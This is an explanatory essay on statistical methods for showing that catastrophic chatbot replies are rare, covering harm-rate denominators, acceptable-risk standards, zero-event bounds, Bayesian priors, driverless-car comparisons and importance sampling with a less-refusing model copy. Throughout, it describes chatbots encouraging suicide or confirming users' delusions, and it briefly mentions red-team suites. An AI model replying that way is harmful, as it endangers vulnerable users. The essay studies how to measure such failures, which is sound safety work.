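# How to Show That Catastrophic Chatbot Conversations Are Rare Across Billions of Chats

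## Defining the event, the denominator and the acceptable rate

Current chatbots run on large language models, which draw each reply at random from a range of likely ones, so the same message can get either a good answer or a bad one. Nearly all conversations are harmless. A few involve someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, and in a few of those the reply makes matters worse. A company that runs a chatbot, or a regulator that oversees it, will eventually have to say how rare those cases are and whether that rate is acceptable.

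Even a low harm rate, meaning the share of conversations that contain a catastrophically bad reply, can produce many events when a service is heavily used. Suppose a service handles 1 billion conversations a week and has a harm rate of 1 in 10 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected count of 100 events a week, or about 5,200 a year. This hypothetical service is the running example throughout.

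Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the same calculation on a smaller scale. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, give one harmful output a day on average. Their footnote mistakes this average for the chance of at least one such output per day, which is about 63% because some days have two or three and others have none. The distinction hardly matters for the service in the running example. If the events are independent, its weekly count will usually vary by chance between roughly 80 and 120, and a week with none is practically impossible.

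A billion conversations a week is a realistic size. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users, who sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 25 messages per user per week. At the same rate, the 1.2 billion users of 2026 would send over 4 billion messages a day.

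### Three factors

For someone to come to harm through a bad reply, three things have to happen in turn, and the rate is the product of their probabilities:

*rate of harmful outcomes = (share of conversations that are risky contexts) × (share of risky contexts that get a harmful reply) × (share of those replies that lead to a harmful outcome)*

A risky context is a conversation where a bad reply could do serious harm, for example because the user is in crisis. A harmful reply is one that breaks a stated standard, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A harmful outcome is an injury to a person, such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode, that the conversation contributed to.

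In an invented breakdown for the running service, 1 conversation in 1,000 is a risky context, which makes a million a week. The model replies harmfully in 1 of every 10,000 of those, which gives the 100 events a week. If 1 in 10 harmful replies leads to a harmful outcome, there are 10 such outcomes a week, or 520 a year. The harm rate of 1 in 10 million is the rate of harmful replies, which is the product of the first two factors. The rate of harmful outcomes is 1 in 100 million.

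Very different services can have the same harm rate. If 1 in 1,000 conversations on one service is risky and its model fails in 1 of every 10,000 of those, it fails in 1 of every 10 million conversations overall. A second service has the same overall rate if only 1 in 100,000 conversations is risky but its model fails in 1 of every 100 of those. The second model is a hundred times as likely to fail a person in crisis, and a tester who ran a few hundred simulated crises would probably catch it failing. The first model would probably pass the same test.

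Each factor needs different evidence. Researchers need real traffic to measure how often risky contexts arise, which depends on who uses the service and what they use it for. They can test how often the model then replies harmfully by sampling its replies to a fixed prompt, having another model play the user, or rerunning old conversations. Chat logs rarely record what happens to the person afterwards, so investigators need medical records, inquests, court files and studies that compare users with non-users.

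The second factor, the failure rate in risky contexts, is an average over those contexts in the proportions in which they really occur. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI scored a new version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the company's standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Most real risky contexts are probably much easier than the test set, so the remaining 9% should not be used as the second factor.

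The split also leaves out damage that may occur without an identifiable bad reply. For example, OpenAI tracks what it calls emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Months of friendly messages could cause this without any one of them breaking a rule, so the event for this kind of harm has to be a pattern across many conversations.

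### The denominator

Suppose the service has 200 million users, who each hold five conversations a week and send five messages in each. That is again 25 messages per user per week, the pace of ChatGPT's users in mid-2025. The same 100 harmful replies a week then give four different rates.

| Denominator | Volume | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 5 billion a week | 1 in 50 million |
| Conversation | 1 billion a week | 1 in 10 million |
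| User-week (one person using the service in one week) | 200 million a week | 1 in 2 million |
| User-year | 200 million a year | about 1 in 38,000 |

The last row assumes that the same people stay all year and that no one receives two harmful replies. All four rows are true, though the top and bottom differ by a factor of 1,300. A company that wants to reassure people will be tempted to cite the first row, and a plaintiff's lawyer the last.

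A per-message rate suits laboratory tests because they sample individual replies. A per-conversation rate suits harm that builds up over several turns, but it needs rules for how to treat a thread that a user keeps open for months and whether to count ten harmful replies in one thread once or ten times. A rate per user-year suits comparisons with other dangers, since safety regulators usually express those as a risk per person per year.

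Harm rates per message or per conversation can also fall without the service becoming any safer. Suppose the example service launches a programming tool that adds another billion conversations a week, none of them risky. The harm rate per conversation halves to 1 in 20 million, but 100 people a week still receive the same harmful replies. OpenAI has reported a total that combines products in this way. The billion active users it announced in mid-2026 included users of its programming model Codex and other products as well as ChatGPT (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

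Each user's risk can also rise while the rate per conversation stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. If users of the example service came to hold 50% more conversations at an unchanged rate per conversation, each user's yearly risk would rise from 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 26,000, and a dashboard that tracked only the rate per conversation would not show the increase.

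Per-user rates are hard to calculate accurately because nobody knows exactly how many users there are. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted logged-in users by their login and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. The figure of 1.2 billion users may or may not rest on the same method. If it represented only 900 million people, the risk per user would be a third higher.

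Sometimes the event changes along with the denominator. In October 2025, OpenAI reported signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but the message figure also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so one figure can't be calculated from the other.

### What counts as the event

"Catastrophic" has no settled meaning for conversations. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, according to the training company Sassofia (2023). A chat that ends in one person's suicide would not meet that definition, but most people would call it catastrophic. Anyone who makes a claim about catastrophic conversations therefore has to write down a definition before counting them.

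For the service in the running example, the definition might require that the user has disclosed an intention to kill themselves or someone else, or shows clear signs of psychosis, and that the reply encourages the act, helps with it, or confirms the delusion behind it. These events would form the top level of a severity scale. The next level down would be replies that carry on as if there were no danger, and the lowest would be kind replies that leave out the crisis line. All 100 events a week in the example belong to the top level. The lower levels would be far more common, so a rate that pooled all three would mostly measure how often replies leave out the crisis line.

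Published figures often pool minor and severe failures. OpenAI reported that its update cut the rate of replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. A reply can fail that standard in minor ways or in terrible ones. The drop is good evidence that replies improved overall, but the rate of the worst replies could have fallen by more than that or by much less.

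People disagree when they apply a written definition. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and different experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Verdicts chosen at random, with equal odds, would match half the time. The cases were hard, and clinicians would presumably agree more often about a reply that urges someone to go through with suicide. This is a reason to define the top level narrowly, although a narrower event is rarer and so takes more testing to measure.

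Automated judges are models that label replies as harmful or not, and their labels also depend on where researchers set the cutoff. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each reply a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a cutoff of 0.5, some of their harm rates would very likely have been higher for the same models.

Conversations that could lead to many deaths at once, for instance by helping someone build a weapon, need a separate definition and a separate claim. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The running service holds 52 billion conversations a year, so it would meet that limit only if no more than 1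 conversation in 260 trillion led to such an event. That rate is about 26 million times lower than 1 in 10 million. HSE wrote the criterion for single industrial sites and cautions that it may not suit very different risks, so it is only a rough guide here.

### What could make a rate acceptable

Deciding whether 100 events a week is too many requires a standard, which measurement can't supply. At least four standards are available, and they lead to very different conclusions about the same service.

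The simplest way to set an acceptable rate is to cap the number of events per year, however much people use the service. With a cap of 10 harmful replies a year, the service would have to reduce its rate to 1 in 5.2 billion conversations, which is 1/520 of its present rate. If its traffic then doubled, the permitted rate would halve.

The argument for a ceiling is that the public reacts to totals. HSE accepts that an activity can pose a low average risk to each person while the total risk across the population remains unacceptable, and it mentions the response to railway disasters. It also describes a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993 that killed four young people. Britain responded by requiring licences for companies that sell adventure activities, even though the historic risk of death was low and the state normally reserves licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants.

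The main objection to a ceiling on the number of events is that it limits a service's size as much as its danger. If the service in the running example were split into ten companies with a tenth of the traffic each, each company would have 520 events a year. All ten would meet a ceiling of 600 that the original service exceeds, even though the same people would be hurt. A ceiling also doesn't account for the good that the other conversations do.

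A limit on each person's yearly risk avoids the problem of size. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", HSE considers a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable, more or less regardless of the benefits. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

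If we count every harmful outcome in the running example as a death, to be cautious, 520 deaths a year among 200 million users is a yearly risk of 1 in 385,000 per user. That falls in the middle band and is close to the yearly risk of being killed at work in Britain's service sector in 1999/2000, which HSE gives as 1 in 388,565. The standard is appealing because it is fair, in that everyone is entitled to the same minimum protection whether the service has a thousand users or a billion.

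But with 200 million users, the service's risk would not count as unacceptable until it caused 20,000 deaths a year, and 200 deaths a year would count as broadly acceptable. An average over all users also includes people who only ask for recipes, so the risk to a vulnerable user may be many times higher. HSE faced this problem with domestic gas. The yearly risk of death averaged 1 in 1,510,000 across the population, which was within the broadly acceptable range. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

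These numbers may not carry over to chatbots, either. HSE calls them guidelines and says that they rarely decide a case. The guide to tolerable risk published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that hazards differ between industries and that the limits for nuclear power need not apply everywhere. It does call for every industry to be clear about the size of the risk and the limits within which to regulate it.

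Engineers usually want a target they can design to. A famous one is aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance, per flight hour, of any given catastrophic failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, accident records suggested that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, so the aim became less than one per 10 million for all systems together. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could kill, each gets a hundredth of that total, which is one in a billion.

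This method is useful because it starts from the safety record, sets a somewhat better goal, and divides that goal among the parts so that each team knows its share before anything flies. A chatbot company could likewise set an overall limit on catastrophic replies and divide it among categories such as suicide, psychosis and violence.

Aviation's figure of 1 in a billion is too lax for the running service. Applied per conversation, it would still mean 52 catastrophic replies a year, which aviation would not consider a success. In *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all airplanes of a type. If "not expected" means an expected count of 0.1, applying that definition to the running service over five years gives a limit of 1 in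 2.6 trillion conversations. Following aviation's principle therefore requires a rate 2,600 times lower than copying its number. Aircraft engineers can also often calculate a tiny probability from the measured failure rates of separate parts with backups. That method doesn't work for a language model, because it has no such parts and every copy of it shares the same faults.

The fourth standard compares the chatbot's harms and benefits with what would have happened without it. HSE reasons this way about electricity, which kills some people every year, at an individual risk of about 1 in a million, but saves many more through light, heat and life-support machines. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have talked to a friend, or to nobody. A company could also push its rate of harmful replies close to zero by having the model refuse to discuss suicide at all,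 and only this standard of the four would account for the help that users lose as a result.

Nobody observes what would have happened without the chatbot. The example service has a million risky conversations a week and contributes to 10 harmful outcomes. If its good replies prevent one harmful outcome in every 50,000 risky conversations, it averts 20 a week and does more good than harm. At one in every 200,000, it averts 5 and does more harm than good. The answer therefore depends on this prevention rate, which would be extremely hard to measure and which a company has every reason to overestimate.

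The comparison is also open to a moral objection. Used alone, it would allow any number of deaths as long as the service saved more people elsewhere. HSE similarly objects that purely cost-benefit criteria set no upper bound on risk. Its own framework limits individual risk and weighs costs and benefits below that limit. An operator must still make cheap improvements even if its service's benefits outweigh its harms. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, and more for risks that people especially dread. By that measure, a safeguard that prevented 100 of the running service's 520 deaths a year would be worth at least £100 million annually. A company that declined to spend £20 million on it would fail HSE's test, however many lives its chatbot saved on balance.

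## How many conversations a direct test needs

The most direct way to check a service against a limit is to pick conversations at random, examine each one and count the harmful replies. When harmful replies are rare, the count will often be zero. A large enough sample with no harmful replies makes high rates implausible, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If a conversation goes wrong with probability *p*, it goes right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all go right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

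*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

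If the sample contains one event, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one event or none.

| Rate to rule out | Conversations needed with no events | Conversations needed with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |
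| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million |

To show that the running service's harm rate is below 1 in 10 million, a company therefore needs 30 million conversations without a harmful reply. The service handles that many conversations in five hours, so the hard part is checking them all correctly. A person who spent two minutes on each would need a million hours, or about 500 working years. An automated judge is fast enough, but if it misses half the harmful replies, the required sample doubles.

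The service would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. Its true rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, so 30 million conversations would contain three harmful replies on average, and the test allows none. A service with half that rate would still pass only 22% of the time. To give the safer service a good chance, the company could plan a larger test that allows some harmful replies. With 194 million conversations and up to 12 harmful replies allowed, the safer service would pass about 82% of the time.

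The company has to choose the sample size in advance. Suppose it plans for 30 million conversations, sees one event, and then continues to 47 million because the table lists one allowed event at that size. A service whose true rate is exactly at the limit could then pass at either size, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

Some of the limits in the previous section would require far more conversations. Showing that a service produces fewer than 10 harmful replies a year takes three-tenths of a year of its entire traffic without a single harmful reply. The limit of 1 in 2.6 trillion that follows from aviation's principle would take 7.8 trillion conversations without an event, or 150 years of the example service's traffic.

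Published tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used suites of safety questions, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on that suite would show only that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 1 in 700.

Tests on real conversations have been larger. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They found three cases in which a user at risk of self-harm got no crisis resources, and no such cases for users at risk of suicide. Clinicians reviewed only conversations that an automated judge had flagged and Ash's own safety classifier had not, so they could have missed other failures. Even if the count of zero for suicide risk is correct, the rule of three gives an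 upper bound of 1 in 6,700 conversations. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would have 150,000 such failures a week.

A tester can save a lot of work by checking only risky contexts. If these make up 1 conversation in 1,000, the running service's 30 million conversations include about 30,000 risky ones. If the tester could identify them reliably, checking all 30,000 and finding no failures would be enough, because it would show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in risky contexts. The tester would also need to estimate how common risky contexts are, which adds uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the caution built into rule-of-three bounds compounds when several are combined, so multiplying an upper bound for each factor usually gives a more cautious answer than 95% confidence requires.

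### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Someone in a psychotic episode may come back to the same delusion every day, and a model that went along with it on Monday is likely to do so again on Tuesday.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the required sample size. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *ρ* is the correlation between conversations of the same user. With 50 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the test needs 177 million conversations instead of 30 million.

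A correlation of 0.1 is very strong for a rare event. If one of a user's conversations has gone wrong, each of the other 49 has about a 10% chance of having gone wrong too, compared with 1 in 10 million for a conversation picked at random. Harmful replies are then concentrated among fewer users, so a sample of users is more likely to miss all of them.

As Kaur notes, the design effect is only an approximation here. A beta-binomial model, which gives each user a separate failure rate, is more principled. Under that model, the test would need about 86 million conversations for the same correlation. But 177 million is the most that any pattern with this correlation could require, so it is safer to plan with.

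Nobody seems to know the real correlation for harmful replies. A tester could largely avoid the problem by taking one conversation from each of 30 million users, with heavier users more likely to be picked. Conversations from different users might still be linked, for example if a way to get round the model's safeguards spreads on social media. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence. The assessor states how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely, and the method carries that doubt into the result.

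Sampling several replies to the same prompt causes the same problem. Kaur describes a test that Anthropic reported for its model Claude 2, with five replies sampled for each of 328 prompts. Anthropic said that four prompts had produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual replies, and readers can't calculate the rate per reply because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies failed.

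The tested conversations must also match real use. Suppose the testers were mostly programmers, and only 1 in 10,000 of their conversations involved a risky context, compared with 1 in 1,000 in real use. Their 30 million conversations would include 3,000 risky ones. If none of those led to harm, the bound on the service's real harm rate would be 1 in 1 million, ten times weaker than the bound the rule of three gives for 30 million conversations. A test with no risky contexts would give no useful bound, however large it was.

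Standard safety tests don't look much like ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The suites' designers wanted to imitate attackers, so this difference doesn't make them bad tests. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

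Finally, the model has to stay the same throughout the test, because conversations with an older version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

### What a prior belief adds

The rule of three uses only the test results. A company may have other reasons to think its model is safe, such as the record of a similar model or the way it trained this one. Bayesian statistics can include these reasons through a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates representing what the tester believed before the test.

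Suppose a test finds no events in 1 million conversations. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in a million, the same as the rule of three. A Beta(1, 10 million) prior gives about 0.27 in a million, which is 11 times lower, mainly because that prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen 10 million clean conversations. Its upper bound was already 0.30 in a million before the test began.

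If the true rate were 1 in a million, the test would still have a 37% chance of finding no events. The company with the strong prior would then report a bound just over a quarter of the true rate.

Even priors meant to assume as little as possible can give different bounds. For the same data, the flat prior gives a bound of 3 in a million, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9 in a million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such conflicts that it is better to state what one believes and use that as the prior. It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. Using one's own beliefs is good advice for a surgeon who knows how similar operations have gone, but it is riskier for a company judging its own product. The company should at least publish the flat-prior result next to its preferred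 one, so that readers can see how much comes from the test.

### The older argument about software

Engineers debated this problem for aircraft and nuclear plants long before chatbots existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

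Direct testing still takes too long if programmers fix each bug as it appears. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the common bugs show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in real life but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A chatbot is much closer to this exception than an autopilot is, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and simulated users can reply at any hour without long pauses. A limit of 1 in 10 million conversations is also far less strict than the flight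 system's target. However, Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For chatbots, this checking probably limits testing more than running the conversations does.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating future reliability from a failure-free record. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time *t₀* without failure will survive a further time *t* with probability *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). It therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, after 30 million clean conversations, the running service would have about a 3% chance of getting through its next billion conversations, or one week of use, without a harmful reply.

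Stronger claims need either a much longer test or a strong prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini thought that software developers could rarely justify such a belief, because a good record with earlier products is weak evidence about a new one.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and stood by their basic message, with some changes. Fast, cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so much of the doubt was now about whether the test setup and the checker could be trusted. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no one can demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed number. What a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence is practical to collect. They suggested that if a requirement can't be demonstrated, society can openly accept a weaker one for the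 early life of a system, rather than claim more than the evidence supports.

Other researchers have tried to make prior beliefs safe to use through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system has met its design goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, for a test without failures, this prior puts all its probability on two failure rates, the goal itself and a rate just too high to be acceptable.

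Suppose the service's designers aimed for 1 harmful reply in 1 billion conversations, and an assessor wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the designers met their goal, about 7.5 million clean conversations are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the test needs 52 million, more than the 30 million under the rule of three. No amount of clean testing will support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1 billion, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal.

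This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini, since a modest and explicit belief can cut the test by three-quarters. But the assessor still has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for a driverless car, the justification could come from a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car safely, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A chatbot's backup is usually another learned model trained to detect danger, so it is much harder to verify. Failures also sharply increase the amount of testing the method requires. In one of their examples, where 43 people have died, it requires 79 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion under a standard analysis.

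Assessors can also build up confidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys a few vehicles first and adds more as their safe operation supports stronger predictions. A chatbot company could do the same by releasing a model to 1% of users first, provided it could tell whether anything had gone wrong.

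### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars are a well-known recent case of this problem. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016) estimated how far they would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Zhao and colleagues report that RAND's figure for demonstrating a 20% improvement was about 5 billion miles.

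Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has almost reached the first number. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about three fatal events over that distance, so even if Waymo's cars had had none, that would barely have shown that they were as safe as human drivers. None of the four main outcomes in Waymo's published analysis covers deaths alone.

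Waymo instead relies on less severe events, which are more common. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% upper bound for a count of three is about 7.8, so chance can't explain the gap. Waymo's cars also had about 183 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected from human drivers. An independent study found that they had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

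This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. Like any test on a particular mix, it covers only that mix, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. A chatbot company could likewise count the milder failures on its severity scale and get useful numbers much sooner, but it would have to show that mild and catastrophic failures rise and fall together. That link is plausible for cars because minor and serious crashes both involve a collision. But a chatbot that learned to add a crisis hotline number to every reply would have far fewer mild failures, and it might still confirm delusions as often as before.

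Waymo could do this analysis because crashes leave records. A crash happens at a particular time and place, and the car's sensors usually detect it. Federal rules require the operator to report even minor damage, and the regulator can investigate if reports seem to be missing. Waymo compares only crashes in which another vehicle, person or object touched its car, whoever was at fault, so it doesn't have to judge which injuries the car caused. Police records provide a benchmark for human drivers, though the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares injury crashes.

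Most harm from chatbots leaves no such record. A suicide attempt happens away from the screen, perhaps weeks after the conversation, and the company may hear about it only if a relative or a lawyer gets in touch. A doctor may not know that the patient was using a chatbot. No physical contact connects the injury to the conversation, as it does in a car crash, and there is no established benchmark for how often the same people would have come to harm without it. If car crashes went unrecorded to the same extent, the cars would have looked very safe after 271 million miles even if they were not.

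## Estimating rare replies to a fixed prompt with importance sampling

Direct tests are slow because almost every conversation examined is harmless. A tester who can alter the model can work faster by making harmful replies common, counting them, and then correcting the count for the alteration. This method, called importance sampling, is simplest to apply to a chatbot one prompt at a time.

### Why one reply per prompt misleads

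A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Many safety tests draw only one reply per prompt, which treats this probability as if it were 0 or 1.

Angell and colleagues measured how much such tests miss, using 313 harmful requests that contained no tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They first collected each model's "greedy" reply, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is the one the model rates most likely. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, replied harmfully to five of the requests (1.6%). They then sampled 10,000 replies to each request with the usual randomness, and 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

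Other models showed the same pattern. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also depended on the number of replies sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 replies.

The 74% shows that the probability of a harmful reply is above zero for most of the requests, but not how large it is. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries, so the 74% doesn't mean that Llama usually gives harmful replies.

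### The estimator

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives the reply *x* to the prompt, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if that reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability *P* is the total probability of all the harmful replies:

*P = Σ p(x) h(x)*

The tester draws replies from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), called the proposal distribution. It usually comes from a copy of the same model, altered so that it refuses less often. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

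*P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)*

The right-hand side is the average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over replies drawn from the altered copy. The tester can therefore draw *n* replies from the copy and estimate *P* by

*estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)*

The ratio *w* is the importance weight. If the real model gives a certain harmful reply once in a million tries and the copy gives it once in a thousand, the copy produces the reply 1,000 times as often as the real model, and the reply's weight of 1/1,000 cancels this out.

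This cancellation makes the estimator unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests equals the true probability. This holds even if the copy doesn't resemble the real model. But the copy must be able to produce every harmful reply that the real model can, because a reply with *q*(*x*) = 0 would never enter the average.

To compute the weights, the tester needs each reply's probability under both models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The tester runs each finished reply through both models, then divides its probability under the model being tested by its probability under the model that generated it.

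Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the altered copy replies harmfully 20% of the time. Out of 500 replies from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. If all the weights are equal, the estimate varies only because the number of harmful replies varies by chance, and the relative error is about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million replies for the same precision.

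In practice the weights are never all equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimator's variance into one part that comes from the scarcity of hits and another from the unevenness of their weights. If *r* is the share of the copy's replies that are harmful, and *c* is the standard deviation of the weights among those replies divided by their mean, their formula gives

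*relative error = √[(1 − r + c²) / (r n)]*

| Unevenness of the weights (*c*) | Relative error with 500 replies | Plain samples needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.25 million |
| 1 | 13% | 556,000 |
| 3 | 31% | 102,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 9,900 |

In this example, importance sampling is 2,500 times as efficient as plain sampling when the weights are even, but only 20 times as efficient at *c* = 10. Most of the effort in designing a good proposal therefore goes into keeping the weights even, because making harmful replies common is comparatively easy.

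### How the estimate goes wrong

The weights become uneven mainly because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the real model's probability for each token is 5% higher than the copy's, the weight of a 200-token reply is about 17,000, and if it is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Real replies contain both higher and lower ratios, but the spread of the weights still grows quickly with length. If the ratio varies at random by about 10% from token to token, *c* is about 2.5 for replies of 200 tokens and about 150 for replies of 1,000 tokens, so the longer replies require roughly 3,000 times as many samples.

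When a few replies carry nearly all the total weight, the weights have collapsed, and the estimate depends on whether the sample happened to include one of those replies. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the copy close to the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, and they can switch to the original model after the opening of the reply. If half of the blend comes from the original, no token's ratio can exceed 2. If they also switch to the original after 10 tokens, every later ratio is exactly 1, so the weight of the whole reply can't exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That limit is still two million times the typical weight in the example above, so it rules out only the most extreme weights.

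A more serious problem arises when the model can fail in a way that the altered copy rarely does. Suppose the real model fails a suicidal user in two ways. In 1 of every 100,000 replies it openly encourages suicide, and in 9 of every 100,000 it gently agrees that the user's situation is hopeless. The true probability of failure is again 1 in 10,000. The altered copy openly encourages suicide in 20% of its replies, but gently agrees that the situation is hopeless in only 1 of every 100,000.

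With 500 replies, the tester has a 99.5% chance of seeing no gentle failure, and the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 0.5% of tests, a gentle failure appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate rises to about 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. The average over all possible tests is exactly right, but a company that runs one test will almost certainly get the low estimate.

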